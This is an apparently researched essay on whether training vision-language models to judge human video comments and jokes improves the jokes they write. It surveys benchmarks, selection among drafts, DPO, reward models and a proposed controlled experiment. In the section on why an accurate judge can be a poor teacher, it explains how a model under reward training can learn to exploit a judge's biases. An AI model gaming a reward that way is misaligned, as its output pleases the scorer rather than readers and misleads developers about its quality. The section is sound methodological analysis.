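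Their benchmark, AlignEval, works well for this purpose. Combined with IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, it ranked 23 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' responses. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. But IFEval tests what models write, so the correlation isn't due to judging alone.

In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each request, they had one model write two responses of similar length, the first meeting every item on a list of criteria and the second failing one to five of them. They tested whether 16 base models could pick the better response, and compared the results with how well the finished versions of those models wrote. They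 report correlations above 0.9 between the two on medical, legal and financial, instruction-following, and creative writing tasks.

This correlation is the most relevant to comments because it includes creative writing. But some base models scored below 50% when choosing between two responses, including Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 42.1% on creative writing. A model that couldn't tell good writing from bad should get about half of the pairs right, so the score probably also reflects whether a model can handle the long prompts and give a valid answer. That general competence would help with almost any task, including writing.

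Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with reinforcement learning on medical questions, and the models' final ranking matched their predictions. This is encouraging, but a random guess at the order of three models would be right one time in six. They consider the ability to tell good responses from bad ones necessary but not sufficient for good writing, because a model might recognise the right response without being able to produce it, particularly in highly creative tasks.

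These correlations are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show that training a model to judge will improve its writing. Larger models with better training data tend to be better at most things, including both judging and writing. In the study of base models, Gemma3's average judging score rises from 45.4% to 61.8% between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, and the larger version probably writes better too. Fine-tuning the smaller version on judging exercises could raise its judging score to 61.8% without giving it any of the larger version's other advantages.

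In GODBench, Qwen2-VL was better than GPT-4o at every judging task after fine-tuning. If the correlation across models also held for changes from training, its comments should have become better than GPT-4o's too, which seems unlikely.

Training can break the correlation. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-VL-7B with four models built from it by training in answering questions. When all were prompted to reason first, three of the four did better than the original on image reasoning, but all four did worse at judging, with averages from 32.3 to 59.8 against the original's 62.0. Training a model to judge could similarly improve its judging while making it worse at answering.

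### The link on individual questions

If judging and writing relied on the same knowledge, a model should judge answers best on the questions it can answer itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models on 21 tasks. Each model answered a question and then decided whether another model's answer was correct. As is usual, the models that answered better overall also judged better.

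The pattern on individual questions is harder to interpret because the models approved too many answers. On the writing task, they called answers correct 23 to 36 percentage points more often than they should have. On an easy question, a judge is likely to know the answer, and the answer it is judging is also likely to be correct. A judge that approves everything would therefore score better on the questions it could answer, even if its knowledge did not affect its verdicts.

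Lin and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation. Let G be whether the judge answers the question correctly, J whether its verdict is correct, and A whether the answer it is judging is correct. The correlation between G and J with A held fixed is

(r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) ÷ √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

where r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on. Suppose r_GJ is 0.45, r_GA is 0.5 and r_JA is 0.6. The partial correlation is then only 0.22, so about half of the apparent link came from the answer under review.

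For 11 models on three representative tasks, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. On the writing task it ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 and averaged 0.28. A model's ability to handle a particular writing request therefore only weakly predicts whether it will judge someone else's attempt correctly.

The link becomes much stronger if the judge is given its own answer while it decides, which raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and to as much as 0.93 on the writing task. The increase mostly comes from the method itself, because the model now compares the other answer with its own and will tend to be wrong when its own is wrong. But it suggests that models don't automatically use what they could write when they judge, and they may be no better at using their judgment when they write.

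### Questions with a right answer

Nearly all of the benchmarks that improved in the reinforcement learning experiment have a right answer, unlike writing a comment on a video, such as one of a man eating snow. For example, a model that reads a chart more carefully will do better at telling which of two films earned more.

MMHal-Bench is the exception among Wang and colleagues' answering benchmarks, where the model writes a free-form answer and a grader scores it from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised that score from 3.80 to 3.86, while supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs left it at 3.79. The four other starting models gained between 0.02 and 0.18. These changes are small, and the benchmark mainly measures whether a model invents things that aren't in the image, so it is poorly suited to comments that do this on purpose, such as one in which the man's stomach complains.

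The two explanations for the gain also apply less clearly to comments. A judge can often choose between two answers about an image by noticing that one is false. GODBench's comments on a video all come from people responding to it, and the weaker ones are usually less funny rather than less accurate, so judging them may give a model less practice at seeing what is in the video.

Having the model reason before it judges might help more. To explain why the stomach joke works, the model has to put the idea into words, and it could use the same kind of reasoning to look for a joke about another video. But the reward would still depend on matching Kuaishou's label, so if length helps to predict the label, reinforcement learning would reward the model for reasoning that leads it to pick the shortest comment.

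## Using a trained judge to improve the comments a model writes

A developer can use a good judge to choose among several drafts, select drafts for the writing model to train on, or reward that model during training. Any of these can improve the comments people see, even if training a model to judge doesn't improve its own first drafts.

### Choosing among drafts

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts and a judge keeps one. Suppose 5% of a model's comments are excellent. The chance that eight independent drafts include at least one excellent comment is

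1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

If the judge then picks the excellent comment half the time, 17% of the comments that reach readers are excellent. That is more than three times the original rate, with no change to the model that writes them.

GODBench's selection scores give a rough idea of how much its fine-tuning might help here. The next table keeps the 5% rate and uses Qwen2-VL's accuracy at finding the GOD-level comment among three, four or thirteen. It treats each successful set as having one excellent draft.

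| Drafts | Chance of an excellent draft | Excellent comments published, original judge | Excellent comments published, fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 13 | 48.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

With the original judge, extra drafts would hardly help, because as their number grows, the judge gets worse at finding an excellent one about as fast as the chance of having one rises. With the fine-tuned judge, choosing from thirteen drafts would produce an excellent comment almost three times as often as writing a single draft. Better judging could therefore improve the chosen comments a lot even if the model doesn't get better at writing them. This assumes that Qwen2-VL judges machine-written drafts as well as it judges human comments, which nobody seems to have checked. Machine drafts might be easier to tell apart, since many are plainly dull, or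 harder, since they tend to resemble each other.

That resemblance also undermines the assumption that drafts are independent, and eight drafts that tell the same joke are little more useful than one. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) cites an earlier test of ChatGPT in which 90% of 1,008 jokes were repeats of the same 25.

Selection also can't supply what the writer never produces. A draft has to appear before the judge can choose it, so choosing among eight can multiply a comment's probability by at most eight. If 0.1% of a model's comments are excellent, a developer needs 693 drafts for an even chance of getting one. (The tournament among 128 answers to image questions was an easier case, because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers.)

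### Ripple of Thought

One remedy is to make the drafts more varied before choosing among them. Ripple of Thought, the prompting method from Lei and colleagues, does this in five steps:

1. The model analyses the video, from the text on screen to the plot, emotional tone and cultural background.
2. It lists the main characters and objects, events and settings.
3. It extends this material in four ways and writes a comment from each. It can imagine what happens next, jump several steps further, pick up an overlooked detail, or bring in a meme.
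4. It scores the four comments from 1 to 7 on six criteria, such as conciseness and hidden depth, and keeps the one with the highest total.
5. It shortens the winner and removes anything offensive.

In the paper's snow video example, the drafts include a blueberry that feels out of place, a reference to Robinson Crusoe at the South Pole, and a stomach complaining about the cold. The final version uses the stomach idea and reads "Stomach: What the hell is this?", which is almost the same as the human GOD-level comment.

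The next table compares it with the other four prompting methods in the user study. Chain of thought has the model reason step by step before writing, and the compositional version has it first describe the objects in the scene and their relations. The votes are in percent.

| Prompting method | Qwen2-VL, GPT-4o score | Qwen2-VL, votes | InternVL2.5, GPT-4o score | InternVL2.5, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
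| Plain | 332.65 | 3.2 | 342.23 | 3.1 |
| Five examples | 352.55 | 20.1 | 347.45 | 15.7 |
| Chain of thought | 383.01 | 9.0 | 379.85 | 10.5 |
| Compositional chain of thought | 389.08 | 13.5 | 377.67 | 13.9 |
| Ripple of Thought | 389.68 | 54.2 | 388.59 | 56.5 |

People preferred Ripple of Thought by a wide margin. On Qwen2-VL, it got four times as many votes as compositional chain of thought, but GPT-4o gave the two methods almost the same scores, which would have given a developer little basis for choosing between them.

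The published comparisons include only the complete method, so it's unclear how much the fourth step contributes. In that step, the unmodified model judges its own drafts. The unmodified Qwen2-VL picked the GOD-level comment out of four only 30% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. If it was no better at judging its own drafts, nearly all the benefit came from the earlier steps.

The fine-tuned Qwen2-VL got 50% on the same questions. It could have handled the fourth step of Ripple of Thought by picking the best of the four comments, but Lei and colleagues ran the method only on models without the judging fine-tune.

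### A tuned judge with retries

*HUMORCHAIN* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-tuned judge to decide when a model should rewrite its captions. GPT-5 captions images by following one of four comic strategies, such as irony or treating an object as a metaphor for someone's life. Qwen3-VL-4B, tuned with LoRA, then estimates the probability that the caption is funny. If the estimate is below 0.66, GPT-5 rewrites the caption, up to five times. If no attempt reaches 0.66, the system uses the one the judge rated highest.

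Zhang and colleagues trained the judge on captions from their own system. Five annotators labeled each caption, and it counted as funny if at least two of them said it was. The judge therefore learned from the same kind of text it would later filter, whereas GODBench's judges learned from human comments.

Of 266 validation captions, 120 were funny. The judge accepted 97 captions, and 65 of those were funny. Accepted captions were therefore funny 67% of the time, compared with 45% of all captions. But the judge also rejected 55 funny captions, and the system would need an average of 2.74 attempts for each caption it accepted.

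Bigger models without this training did not work as filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku called 88% to 96% of the captions funny, but only 46% to 47% of the captions they approved were. Newer models may well do better, but in this test a small judge trained on human labels filtered captions better than larger general models did.

The rise from 45% to 67% is in the judge's precision on a fixed set of captions, though Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement in the system's output. The gain applies to the output only if rewritten captions are much like first attempts. Comparisons of finished captions are a better test, but their results conflict. People preferred the version with the judge to the version without it 74.5% of the time. But against a plain GPT-5 prompt, the version with the judge won only 69.5% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the version without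 it.

These results are hard to reconcile. If one scale of funniness explained all the votes, the first two figures would imply that the version with the judge beats the plain prompt about 94% of the time. But against two older captioning systems, adding the judge only raised the win rate from 62.6% to 68.3% and from 78.8% to 86.0%. The judge probably helped, but I wouldn't estimate by how much from these data.

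### Training on the chosen drafts

Retries use computing power for every caption requested. A developer can instead use the judge once to select drafts for a training set, then fine-tune the writer model on them. The loss then includes the words of the comments, which it never did in GODBench's judging exercises.

An early example is LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google described in 2022. Google tuned the model both to write replies and to rate how safe, sensible, specific and interesting they were. It used the ratings to filter the dialogues the model trained on and to rank the model's candidate replies in conversation.

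Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Think Outside the Box*, applied a similar idea to humour with a method called CLoT, short for Creative Leap-of-Thought. They collected more than 130,000 Oogiri answers in English, Chinese and Japanese, mostly responses to images, and named the dataset Oogiri-GO. About 78% of the answers come with like counts. The method has three stages:

1. **Joint training.** Zhong and colleagues turned the answers into more than 500,000 exercises and trained two multimodal models on them with LoRA. In writing exercises, the model has to produce the human answer, and half the time it gets a noun from that answer as a hint. In selection exercises, it picks the human answer from options such as a plain machine-written caption or an answer to another image. In ranking exercises, it orders several answers by likes.
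2. **Self-refinement.** The model writes several new answers to each prompt, about half of them with a random noun as a hint. It ranks them, then chooses between its top two and the human answer. If the human answer wins, the sample is discarded. The remaining answers bring the training set to more than 550,000 examples, and the model trains again.
3. **Selection at the end.** To answer a new prompt, the trained model writes several drafts, ranks them and chooses between the top two. Zhong and colleagues rank first because the model is poor at picking one answer directly from a long list.

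CLoT's selection targets contain the text of the chosen answer as well as its letter. So the model had to write out a joke even when it was learning to judge, though it only had to copy the words.

These are the judging results on image prompts, in percent:

| Task | Chance | Qwen-VL before | Joint training | Full CLoT | CogVLM before | Joint training | Full CLoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
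| Choose 1 of 3 | 33.3 | 23.2 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 37.4 | 47.6 |
| Choose 1 of 4 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 30.5 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Choose 2 of 5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 22.7 | 2.5 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| Ranking, NDCG | – | 62.2 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 69.4 |

Both models started below chance on the three-way questions, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance. Joint training barely changed their ranking scores, so the ranking step in self-refinement probably worked little better than it would have in the original models, and most of the useful filtering must have come from the final choice.

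Zhong and colleagues tested CLoT's writing directly in a user study with 18 prompts and answers from six models. Across 154 questionnaires, or 2,772 votes, people strongly favoured CLoT's answers on all three types of prompt.

The study can't show what the judging exercises contributed, however. CLoT's models also trained on human jokes and on their own selected jokes, and the method chooses among drafts at the end. Zhong and colleagues did train one copy on writing exercises alone, but they tested it on three-way selection, where it fell well short of CLoT. That suggests that practice at writing isn't enough to make a good judge. They report no copy trained only on judging, which is the one that would answer the question here. (Some of the same researchers later built LoTbench to test creative writing more directly.)

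Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on jokes selected from the output of stronger models. For each of 1,200 prompts, mostly news headlines, two larger models wrote 24 jokes in the voices of six comic characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3-70B compared the jokes in pairs, and the top ten for each prompt became the training data. Because stronger models wrote the jokes, the quality of its own drafts didn't limit what the smaller model could learn.

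The student came third among 15 models on 400 new prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model with 120 billion parameters. But Llama 3.3-70B also judged that test, so the student may have learned to match Llama's preferences as well as to be funny. A second judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, ranked the models similarly, although one of the two teachers is also a Qwen model. None of the 15 models was trained on randomly chosen jokes from the same pool, so it's hard to say how much the judge's selection improved the student beyond what it learned from the teachers' writing.

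### Preference pairs and rewards

Training on chosen drafts throws away the information in the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. For a preferred comment w and a rejected comment l on the same video, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l))])

where P is a comment's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers it by making the preferred comment more likely relative to the rejected one. As with the network that learned to classify sentences and then wrote ungrammatical ones, the loss can fall even while both probabilities shrink.

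Ajayi and Mitra tested whether preference training with DPO adds anything to supervised training. They built 6,000 pairs, each with one of the five best and one of the five worst jokes for a prompt, and continued training their student model on them. With Llama as the judge, the supervised model scored 1,128 on the 400-prompt test and the DPO model scored 1,124. With Qwen as the judge, they scored 1,132 and 1,138. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so preference training made no detectable difference.

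A third version did worse, with a score of 1,071 from Llama. It trained on all 24 jokes, each weighted by how far its rating was above or below the average for its prompt. Ajayi and Mitra attribute the lower score to a few highly rated jokes that raised the average and put most of the others below it, so training mainly penalised weak jokes.

The judge may also have been unable to improve the comments much further. On 60 pairs of good jokes, it matched the consensus of three human evaluators 35 times (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance. But if the judge was simply choosing between two jokes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing.

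Preference training worked better in an earlier experiment. In *Small But Funny*, Ravi, Huber and colleagues (2024) first trained BART, a small language model, to imitate Llama 2 70B's humorous rewrites of plain sentences. BART then wrote six versions of each sentence, and Llama 2 chose the funnier of two versions that differed a lot. Training on this feedback beat supervised fine-tuning by a margin of 18% to 20%.

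One likely reason for the difference is the source of the pairs. BART learned from comparisons between its own drafts, so the feedback was about mistakes it made. HumorGen's pairs were jokes by the teachers, including bad ones that the student might never have written. BART also started as a much weaker writer, so it had more room to improve.

ViCo, a 2024 system by Sun and colleagues, writes comments on videos, which makes it closer to GODBench. Lei and colleagues list its dataset as having 20,000 videos and 3 million comments. Sun and colleagues adjusted like counts to reduce bias, trained a reward model to predict the adjusted preferences, and used its scores to improve a comment writer. They reported that ViCo's comments were more engaging than those from earlier methods. This suggests that a judge trained on likes can help a model write video comments, but the improvement came from training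 the writer on the judge's scores, not from training the same model to judge.

### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

A more accurate judge doesn't always produce better comments when used for training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge picks the best human comment 70% of the time, partly because it gives high scores to short comments that start with a name and a colon. This bias barely lowers its accuracy on human comments, since many comments in that format are good. But if the judge gives "Toilet: No!" a score of 0.9, reward training makes the model more likely to write that comment and others like it. Eventually the model might write a line of dialogue for an object in every video. The judge would still score 70% on its original test, since the human comments in it haven't changed.

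Ravi and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. Llama 2 picked the same rewrite as people did as the funnier one in up to 76% of pairs, but in 20% to 25% of cases it picked the longer one when people picked the shorter. They trained BART only on pairs of nearly equal length so that it wouldn't learn to write longer jokes. This approach works for biases that somebody has already noticed. Selection is safer against unknown biases, because choosing among eight drafts can't make any comment more than eight times as likely. Reward training has no such limit, so developers often add a penalty for letting the trained model move too far from the original.

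A judge can also teach badly by giving all of the writer's drafts nearly the same score. In reward training, the initial push on a comment's score is

P(comment) × (reward − average reward)

where the average is over everything the writer might produce. The next table applies this to the writer from the earlier example, which can produce only three comments on the snow video. Judge 1 puts them in the right order but gives them similar scores. Judge 2 wrongly prefers the toilet joke to the stomach joke but spreads its scores widely.

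| Comment | Writing probability | Judge 1's score | Push from judge 1 | Judge 2's score | Push from judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Isn't it that he can't cook?" | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.0025 | 0.10 | −0.165 |
| "Toilet at night: No, buddy, stop!" | 0.25 | 0.51 | +0.0016 | 0.90 | +0.141 |
| "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?" | 0.05 | 0.52 | +0.0008 | 0.80 | +0.023 |

Judge 2 initially pushes the writer towards the best joke 28 times as strongly as judge 1 does, even though it ranks that joke second. With unlimited training, judge 1 would produce the better writer, because training with judge 2 would eventually favour the toilet joke. But judge 2 could easily produce the better writer if the amount of training is realistic.

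Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If a judge's scores vary little across the writer's drafts, training is extremely slow, even if the judge is perfectly accurate. They also showed that a judge can work well for one writer and badly for another, because different writers produce different drafts. Some training algorithms divide the scores by their spread, which makes the training updates larger when the scores are close together but also amplifies the judge's random errors.

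This could easily happen with a judge trained on GODBench. If it sorts comments into three grades and gives all eight of a model's drafts the lowest grade, ordinary, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Plain Qwen2-VL got only 3.2% of the votes in the user study, so many of its drafts might well get that grade. It might learn more from a judge that was worse at recognising GOD-level comments but could tell a dull draft from a slightly less dull one.

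## How to test whether judging gains reach writing

Even if better judging improved a model's comments, a test would show this only if its measure of writing could detect the improvement. The argument's fourth premise was that it could, which is less certain than it sounds. Some common measures would miss a better joke, and others would show an improvement that no reader would notice.

### Overlap with a known good comment

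The easiest measures to run compare a model's comment with the GOD-level one. BLEU-1 is the share of the comment's words that also occur in this reference, with a penalty if the comment is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares vectors from a language model instead of the words themselves, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

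With the stomach joke as the reference and punctuation ignored, the flat question "What is this thing he's eating?" shares five of its six words with the joke and scores 71% on BLEU-1 and 77% on ROUGE-L. The toilet joke shares no words with the reference and scores 0% on both. BERTScore penalizes different wording less, but a new joke also has a new meaning, so it loses points there too.

Overlap does better than this example suggests when it is averaged over thousands of comments. Lei and colleagues' ROUGE-L scores put the five versions of Qwen2-VL in the GODBench user study in the same order as the votes, from 8.32 for the plain model to 11.33 for Ripple of Thought. For InternVL2.5, the two orders differ only by a swap of one neighbouring pair. GPT-4o's ratings followed the votes less closely.

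That justifies reporting ROUGE-L, but not relying on it here. Judging exercises can teach a model how long GOD-level comments are and how they tend to begin. If the model then imitated those features, its comments would overlap more with GOD-level ones even if its jokes were no better.

### Language models as judges of writing

GODBench gives GPT-4o the GOD-level comment and has it rate each model's comment on creativity, quality, style and impact. The quality criterion includes whether the comment reflects the video's main information accurately and comprehensively, though a joke doesn't need to do that. GPT-4o gave its own comments a score of 425.99, and the next best score was 389.68. Lei and colleagues note that it consistently preferred its own comments even when people showed no significant preference for them.

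Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, describe a more extreme case. They collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models. People and an LLM judge rated the stories with authorship hidden. People found the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The LLM judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every machine story a 5.

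A judge like that can't detect an improvement in a model's writing, because it already gives that writing the top score. Its scores for the human stories did vary, but their rank correlation with people's ratings was only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues tested only one open model as the judge, so other models may do better.

Comparing texts in pairs avoids the ceiling but not the disagreement. In *DSArena* (2026), three current models judged 500 pairs of answers from data-science agents and agreed with human votes 66% to 67% of the time. Replacing the human votes with the models' votes changed the ranking of the agents. Agreement seems to be lower for creative work. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), an LLM judge and human reviewers agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63.3% of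 30 pairs, but on which was better written in only 40.0%. (Ties were possible, so chance is below 50%.) When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the judge still preferred the same one on writing quality 83.3% of the time, so its preferences were fairly stable even though they often differed from the reviewers'.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison for humour. It used records of people playing an online version of Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a prompt. Five leading models from late 2025 chose from the same cards in 4,947 rounds, twice each. The models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Picking whichever of the ten cards is generally most popular, without reading the prompt, would have matched 19% of the time.

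No judge could get near 100% on this test, because players differ in what they find funny. More troubling, pairs of models agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time, partly because most of them shared habits. Four of the five chose cards about bodies and sex more often than people did, while GPT-5.2 chose cards about sex less often. A panel of LLM judges would therefore repeat many of the same errors instead of cancelling them out.

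Showing the judge a good human answer can help a lot. In *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts rated machine-written fiction, essays, reports and contracts. An LLM judge given a human reference and a detailed rubric matched the experts' preferences 88% to 92% of the time. Without the reference, agreement fell to between 56% and 72%. But a good contract is probably a better guide to other contracts than a good joke is to other jokes. GPT-4o preferred its own comment even though it was shown the GOD-level one.

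Some evidence also supports LLM judges. On 90 pairs of jokes, *HumorRank* (2026) found no significant difference between how often people agreed with an LLM judge and how often they agreed with each other. That sample is small, and human agreement is a low standard to match. In the human evaluation by Ajayi and Mitra, the three raters agreed on only 31.7% of pairs. If that means all three chose the same joke, random choices would have produced agreement on 25%.

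### A judge trained on the same likes

A judge trained specially on Kuaishou's likes, such as HotComment's popularity predictor, would make this experiment circular. It might learn what Kuaishou's viewers enjoy, but the model under test has learned from the same likes, so the two are likely to share mistakes. If both favour short comments with a colon, for example, the experiment could show an improvement that readers don't see.

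The problem is worse if the same judge also chooses among drafts. Even if its scores were pure noise, the highest-scoring of eight drafts would score 1.4 standard deviations above the average draft. The test therefore needs a different judge to grade the chosen drafts.

A judge trained on likes from somewhere else would make more independent errors, but it may not work on video comments at all. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a scorer trained on ratings of New Yorker captions. The scorer learned to rank captions from contests it hadn't seen, but its rankings of replies in a conversation correlated negatively with the laughter an audience model predicted. The audience model could be wrong too, but the result is some evidence against using a caption scorer on anything other than captions.

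### LoTbench

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to measure creative writing without asking people or an LLM to rate the quality of each answer. Some of them had worked on CLoT and tested it partly with choice and ranking questions. The team now criticizes such questions because a letter doesn't show how the model chose it, and because information leaks. Models may have seen the jokes online, and the options themselves often give the answer away. If a picture of a fish comes with the captions "Alarm clock" and "Fish", anyone can tell which is the joke without being able to come up with it.

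Their alternative, LoTbench, measures how many attempts a model needs to reach a joke as good as a human one. One item shows a freshly caught fish flopping noisily on a table, with the human caption "Vibrant alarm clock". The test goes like this:

1. The model sees the picture, a plain description of it, and the caption with its key words missing: "Vibrant ____".
2. It fills the gap.
3. GPT-4o mini decides whether the answer works in the same way as the human one. "Cell phone" passes, because a ringing phone also jumps about. "Drum" fails, because a drum makes a noise but stays put.
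4. If the answer fails, the model asks a yes-or-no question about the hidden words, gets a reply and tries again. It also gets a clue every five rounds.
5. The test stops after 15 rounds.

LoTbench has 106 such items, and each model attempts every item three times. An attempt that succeeds in round t scores e^(−0.2t), which is 0.82 for the first round and 0.05 for the fifteenth.

The models did badly, needing 13.65 rounds on average. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, needed 12.44. Huang and colleagues also tested 21 people and found that strong models scored about as well as the people, although the long question-and-answer format tired the people more. The models' LoTbench scores correlated strongly with their results on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, but their scores on choice and ranking questions about the same kind of joke did not. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that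 creativity builds on general cognition. A more mundane explanation is that reading instructions and clues carefully helps a model on both LoTbench and MMMU.

LoTbench has the right aim for testing whether judging improves writing, since the model must produce something. But its target is one particular human joke, so a different and equally good caption for the fish would count as a failure. It also doesn't work for some fine-tuned models. Huang and colleagues couldn't use it to test a model they had trained with an improved version of CLoT, because the training had weakened the model's ability to follow context over several turns. The models in the GODBench experiment might have the same problem.

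### Blind comparison by people

The remaining option is to use human readers. Lei and colleagues call expert human judgment "the most trustworthy and accurate form of evaluation" for written comments. The organisers of a humour-writing contest at SemEval-2026, a yearly language-processing competition, also use human readers, who compare entries in pairs to rank them, according to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on one of the entries.

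In the missing experiment, raters would watch a video, read two comments in random order without knowing their source, and pick the better one. They should also be able to say that neither is good. Without that option, a model could win 60% of its comparisons with jokes that no rater finds funny.

Some pairs should have a known answer, such as a GOD-level comment against an ordinary one. If raters can't tell those apart, their votes on the models mean little. Sakabe and colleagues included a similar check when they collected ratings of Oogiri answers from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1's deliberately serious answers averaged 0.98 and its attempts at jokes averaged 1.62, so the raters noticed when the model was trying to be funny. Each rater also saw only one type of answer to each prompt, so that a brilliant human joke wouldn't lower the rating of a model's joke on the same prompt.

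### Six versions of one model

The experiment needs six copies of the same starting model. As in a clinical trial, these are the arms:

- **Untrained:** the starting model as it is.
- **Judging only:** supervised fine-tuning on selection, ranking and classification exercises, as in GODBench.
- **Shuffled labels:** the same exercises with the right answers reassigned at random, keeping each letter as common as before.
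- **Writing only:** supervised fine-tuning with the GOD-level comment as the target.
- **Mixed:** half judging exercises and half writing exercises.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the judging exercises again, but the model reasons freely and earns a reward for the right verdict.

All the trained arms should use the same videos. The four supervised arms should also process the same number of tokens, most of which come from the video frames. Otherwise, an arm might do better only because it was trained on more videos.

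| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Judging only and untrained | Everything the judging exercises change, for better or worse |
| Judging only and shuffled labels | The effect of learning which comments people prefer |
| Shuffled labels and untrained | The effect of the answer format and of extra training on these videos |
| Writing only and untrained | Whether the data and the raters can show an improvement at all |
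| Mixed and writing only | Whether judging exercises are worth the writing exercises they replace |
| Reinforcement learning and judging only | The effect of reasoning before the verdict, and of the training method |

Researchers are most likely to leave out the shuffled arm. Suppose the judging-only model writes better comments than the untrained one. It may have learned what makes a joke good, or two days of training on Kuaishou videos may just have made it better at processing them. The shuffled arm gets the same videos and the same kinds of answer, but it can't learn anything from the labels. If it improves just as much, better judgment didn't cause the improvement.

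Even when the two arms are matched on total tokens, the writing arm has several times as many tokens in its loss, because the target in a selection exercise is a single letter, while GOD-level comments average 21 characters. The experiment shouldn't try to remove this difference, since it is part of what separates the two kinds of exercise.

The mixed arm's result is harder to interpret because it gets only half as many writing exercises as the writing arm. If it does worse than the writing arm, the judging exercises may still have helped a little. Another run on only the mixed arm's writing exercises would show whether they did.

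The reinforcement learning arm can't have the same token count as the other arms, because the model writes several attempts at each question. It also practises reasoning at length, which might improve its comments even if its judgments were no better. Training another copy of the model with rewards only for the format of its answers would control for that, as in the experiment on image questions. The models in every arm should write some comments directly and some after reasoning, so that an effect of changing the prompt isn't mistaken for an effect of training.

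Ideally, researchers would train each arm about three times with different random seeds. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by a point or two, which may be as large as the effect under study.

### One draft, then the best of eight

For the first set of comparisons, each arm should write one comment per video. For the second, it should write eight per video, and a judge should pick one. The single comments test whether better judging improves writing, because the model's judging ability can help only through what it writes. The picked comments also benefit from selection, so a gain that appears only in the second set comes from picking better comments rather than writing them.

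The same judge, most naturally the judging-only model, should choose among the drafts in every arm, so that any differences between arms come from the drafts. It would also be useful to have the untrained model choose among its own drafts. Comparing its choices with the judging-only model's choices from the same eight comments would show how much the judging exercises help a developer who uses the fine-tuned model only to choose comments.

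There is some reason to expect a benefit. Huang and colleagues had Qwen-VL rank machine-written Oogiri answers before and after CLoT training, and compared its rankings with people's votes. The rankings had little relation to the votes before training but matched them much more closely afterward, especially for the best and worst answers. For some prompts, though, the trained model's rankings still ran opposite to the votes.

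The eight drafts also show whether training has reduced variety. If the model now writes only one type of joke, its first draft may be as good as before, but picking the best of the eight will add little. To check for this, people can sort each set of eight into different jokes and count the groups. Automatic measures of repeated words take less work, and the better ones adjust for length, since short texts repeat fewer words anyway.

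### A cheap test before the expensive one

Before hiring raters, researchers can measure the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to comments that people wrote. If learning to judge has influenced writing, fine-tuning should raise the probability of good comments relative to ordinary ones when the model is instructed to write.

For each test video, they would take a GOD-level comment and an ordinary one and calculate

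log P(comment | video, "write a comment")

for both. The score is the share of pairs in which the GOD-level comment is more probable. They would compare this share before and after training, and do the same for the shuffled arm. With one pair for each of the 5,589 test videos, the standard error is about 0.7 of a point.

Length would distort the total log-probabilities, because every extra token makes a comment less probable. Suppose a GOD-level comment has 15 tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0, and an ordinary one has 12 tokens with an average of −3.2. The totals are −45 and −38.4, so the ordinary comment has the higher total only because it is shorter.

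Dividing by the number of tokens fixes most of this, but not all, because the opening words of a comment are usually the hardest to predict and make up a larger share of a short comment. It's safer to pair comments with the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning on judging may also have taught the model which lengths tend to get more likes, and pairing comments of equal length keeps that from being mistaken for a better sense of quality.

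Some comments are also probable under any video, such as "Haha". To correct for that, researchers can subtract the comment's log-probability when the model sees the instruction without the video:

log P(comment | video, instruction) − log P(comment | instruction)

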